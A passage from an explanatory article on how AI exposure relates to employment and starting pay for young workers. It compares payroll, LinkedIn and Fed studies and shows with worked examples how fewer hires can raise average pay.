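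This is compatible with the 19% shortfall because the group with the shortfall is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the people in the payroll data, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed fifths in November 2022. That is under 6% of all workers, so a 19% shortfall among them is about 1% of all jobs. If exposed occupations had 30% of all jobs and lost that many, their share would drop to 29.3%, which would be hard to notice among ordinary changes over three and a half years. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find no widespread job losses. Total employment at the firms they studied grew by about 6%, and by 4% in the most exposed fifth.

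The Yale result shows that AI has not eliminated most jobs in exposed occupations so far, but it provides little evidence about narrow groups such as new graduates.

### Fewer hires, same pay and hours

Employment of young people can fall while everyone who already has a job keeps the same hours and pay, as at the Danish firms that hired less. A study that follows an occupation's workers can't count graduates who never got a job in it, because they have no pay record there.

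In the American data, the shortfall does come from hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that since 2022 young workers in exposed occupations have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs, as have other workers, but the gap in hiring has widened. Economists at the Dallas Fed likewise found no increase in young people moving from exposed jobs into unemployment. Those already unemployed found work about as often as other groups did. According to Davis, the difficulty is among young people entering the labour force.

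In the payroll data, inflation-adjusted starting pay for young workers shows no clear relation to exposure, although lower demand for beginners might be expected to reduce it. Among people of all ages who stayed at the same firm, pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed occupations, but the difference is small compared with the difference in employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that wages may be slow to adjust, or that AI makes some skills less valuable and others more valuable. Their records cover only base pay, so they would not show a cut in bonuses or share awards.

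Frank and colleagues did find a change in pay for beginners. Graduates whose first job was in a more exposed occupation used to earn more than otherwise similar graduates, and about 70% of that advantage disappeared after ChatGPT came out. LinkedIn profiles don't list salaries, so a data company estimated them from details such as job title, employer and location. The result may therefore mean that graduates started in less well-paid positions, rather than that employers cut the pay for a given position.

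Hiring fewer beginners can raise average pay. If an occupation has 80 young workers on $1,000 a week and 920 others on $2,000, average pay is $1,920. With 15 fewer young workers it is $1,934, a rise of 0.7% even though nobody got a raise. Studies that average pay over whoever is in an occupation each month, as Chen and colleagues did, would show this as an increase. The same effect may partly explain rising pay in computer systems design. Davis reports that average weekly wages there have risen by 16.7% since autumn 2022, more than twice the national figure, while employment has fallen by 5%.
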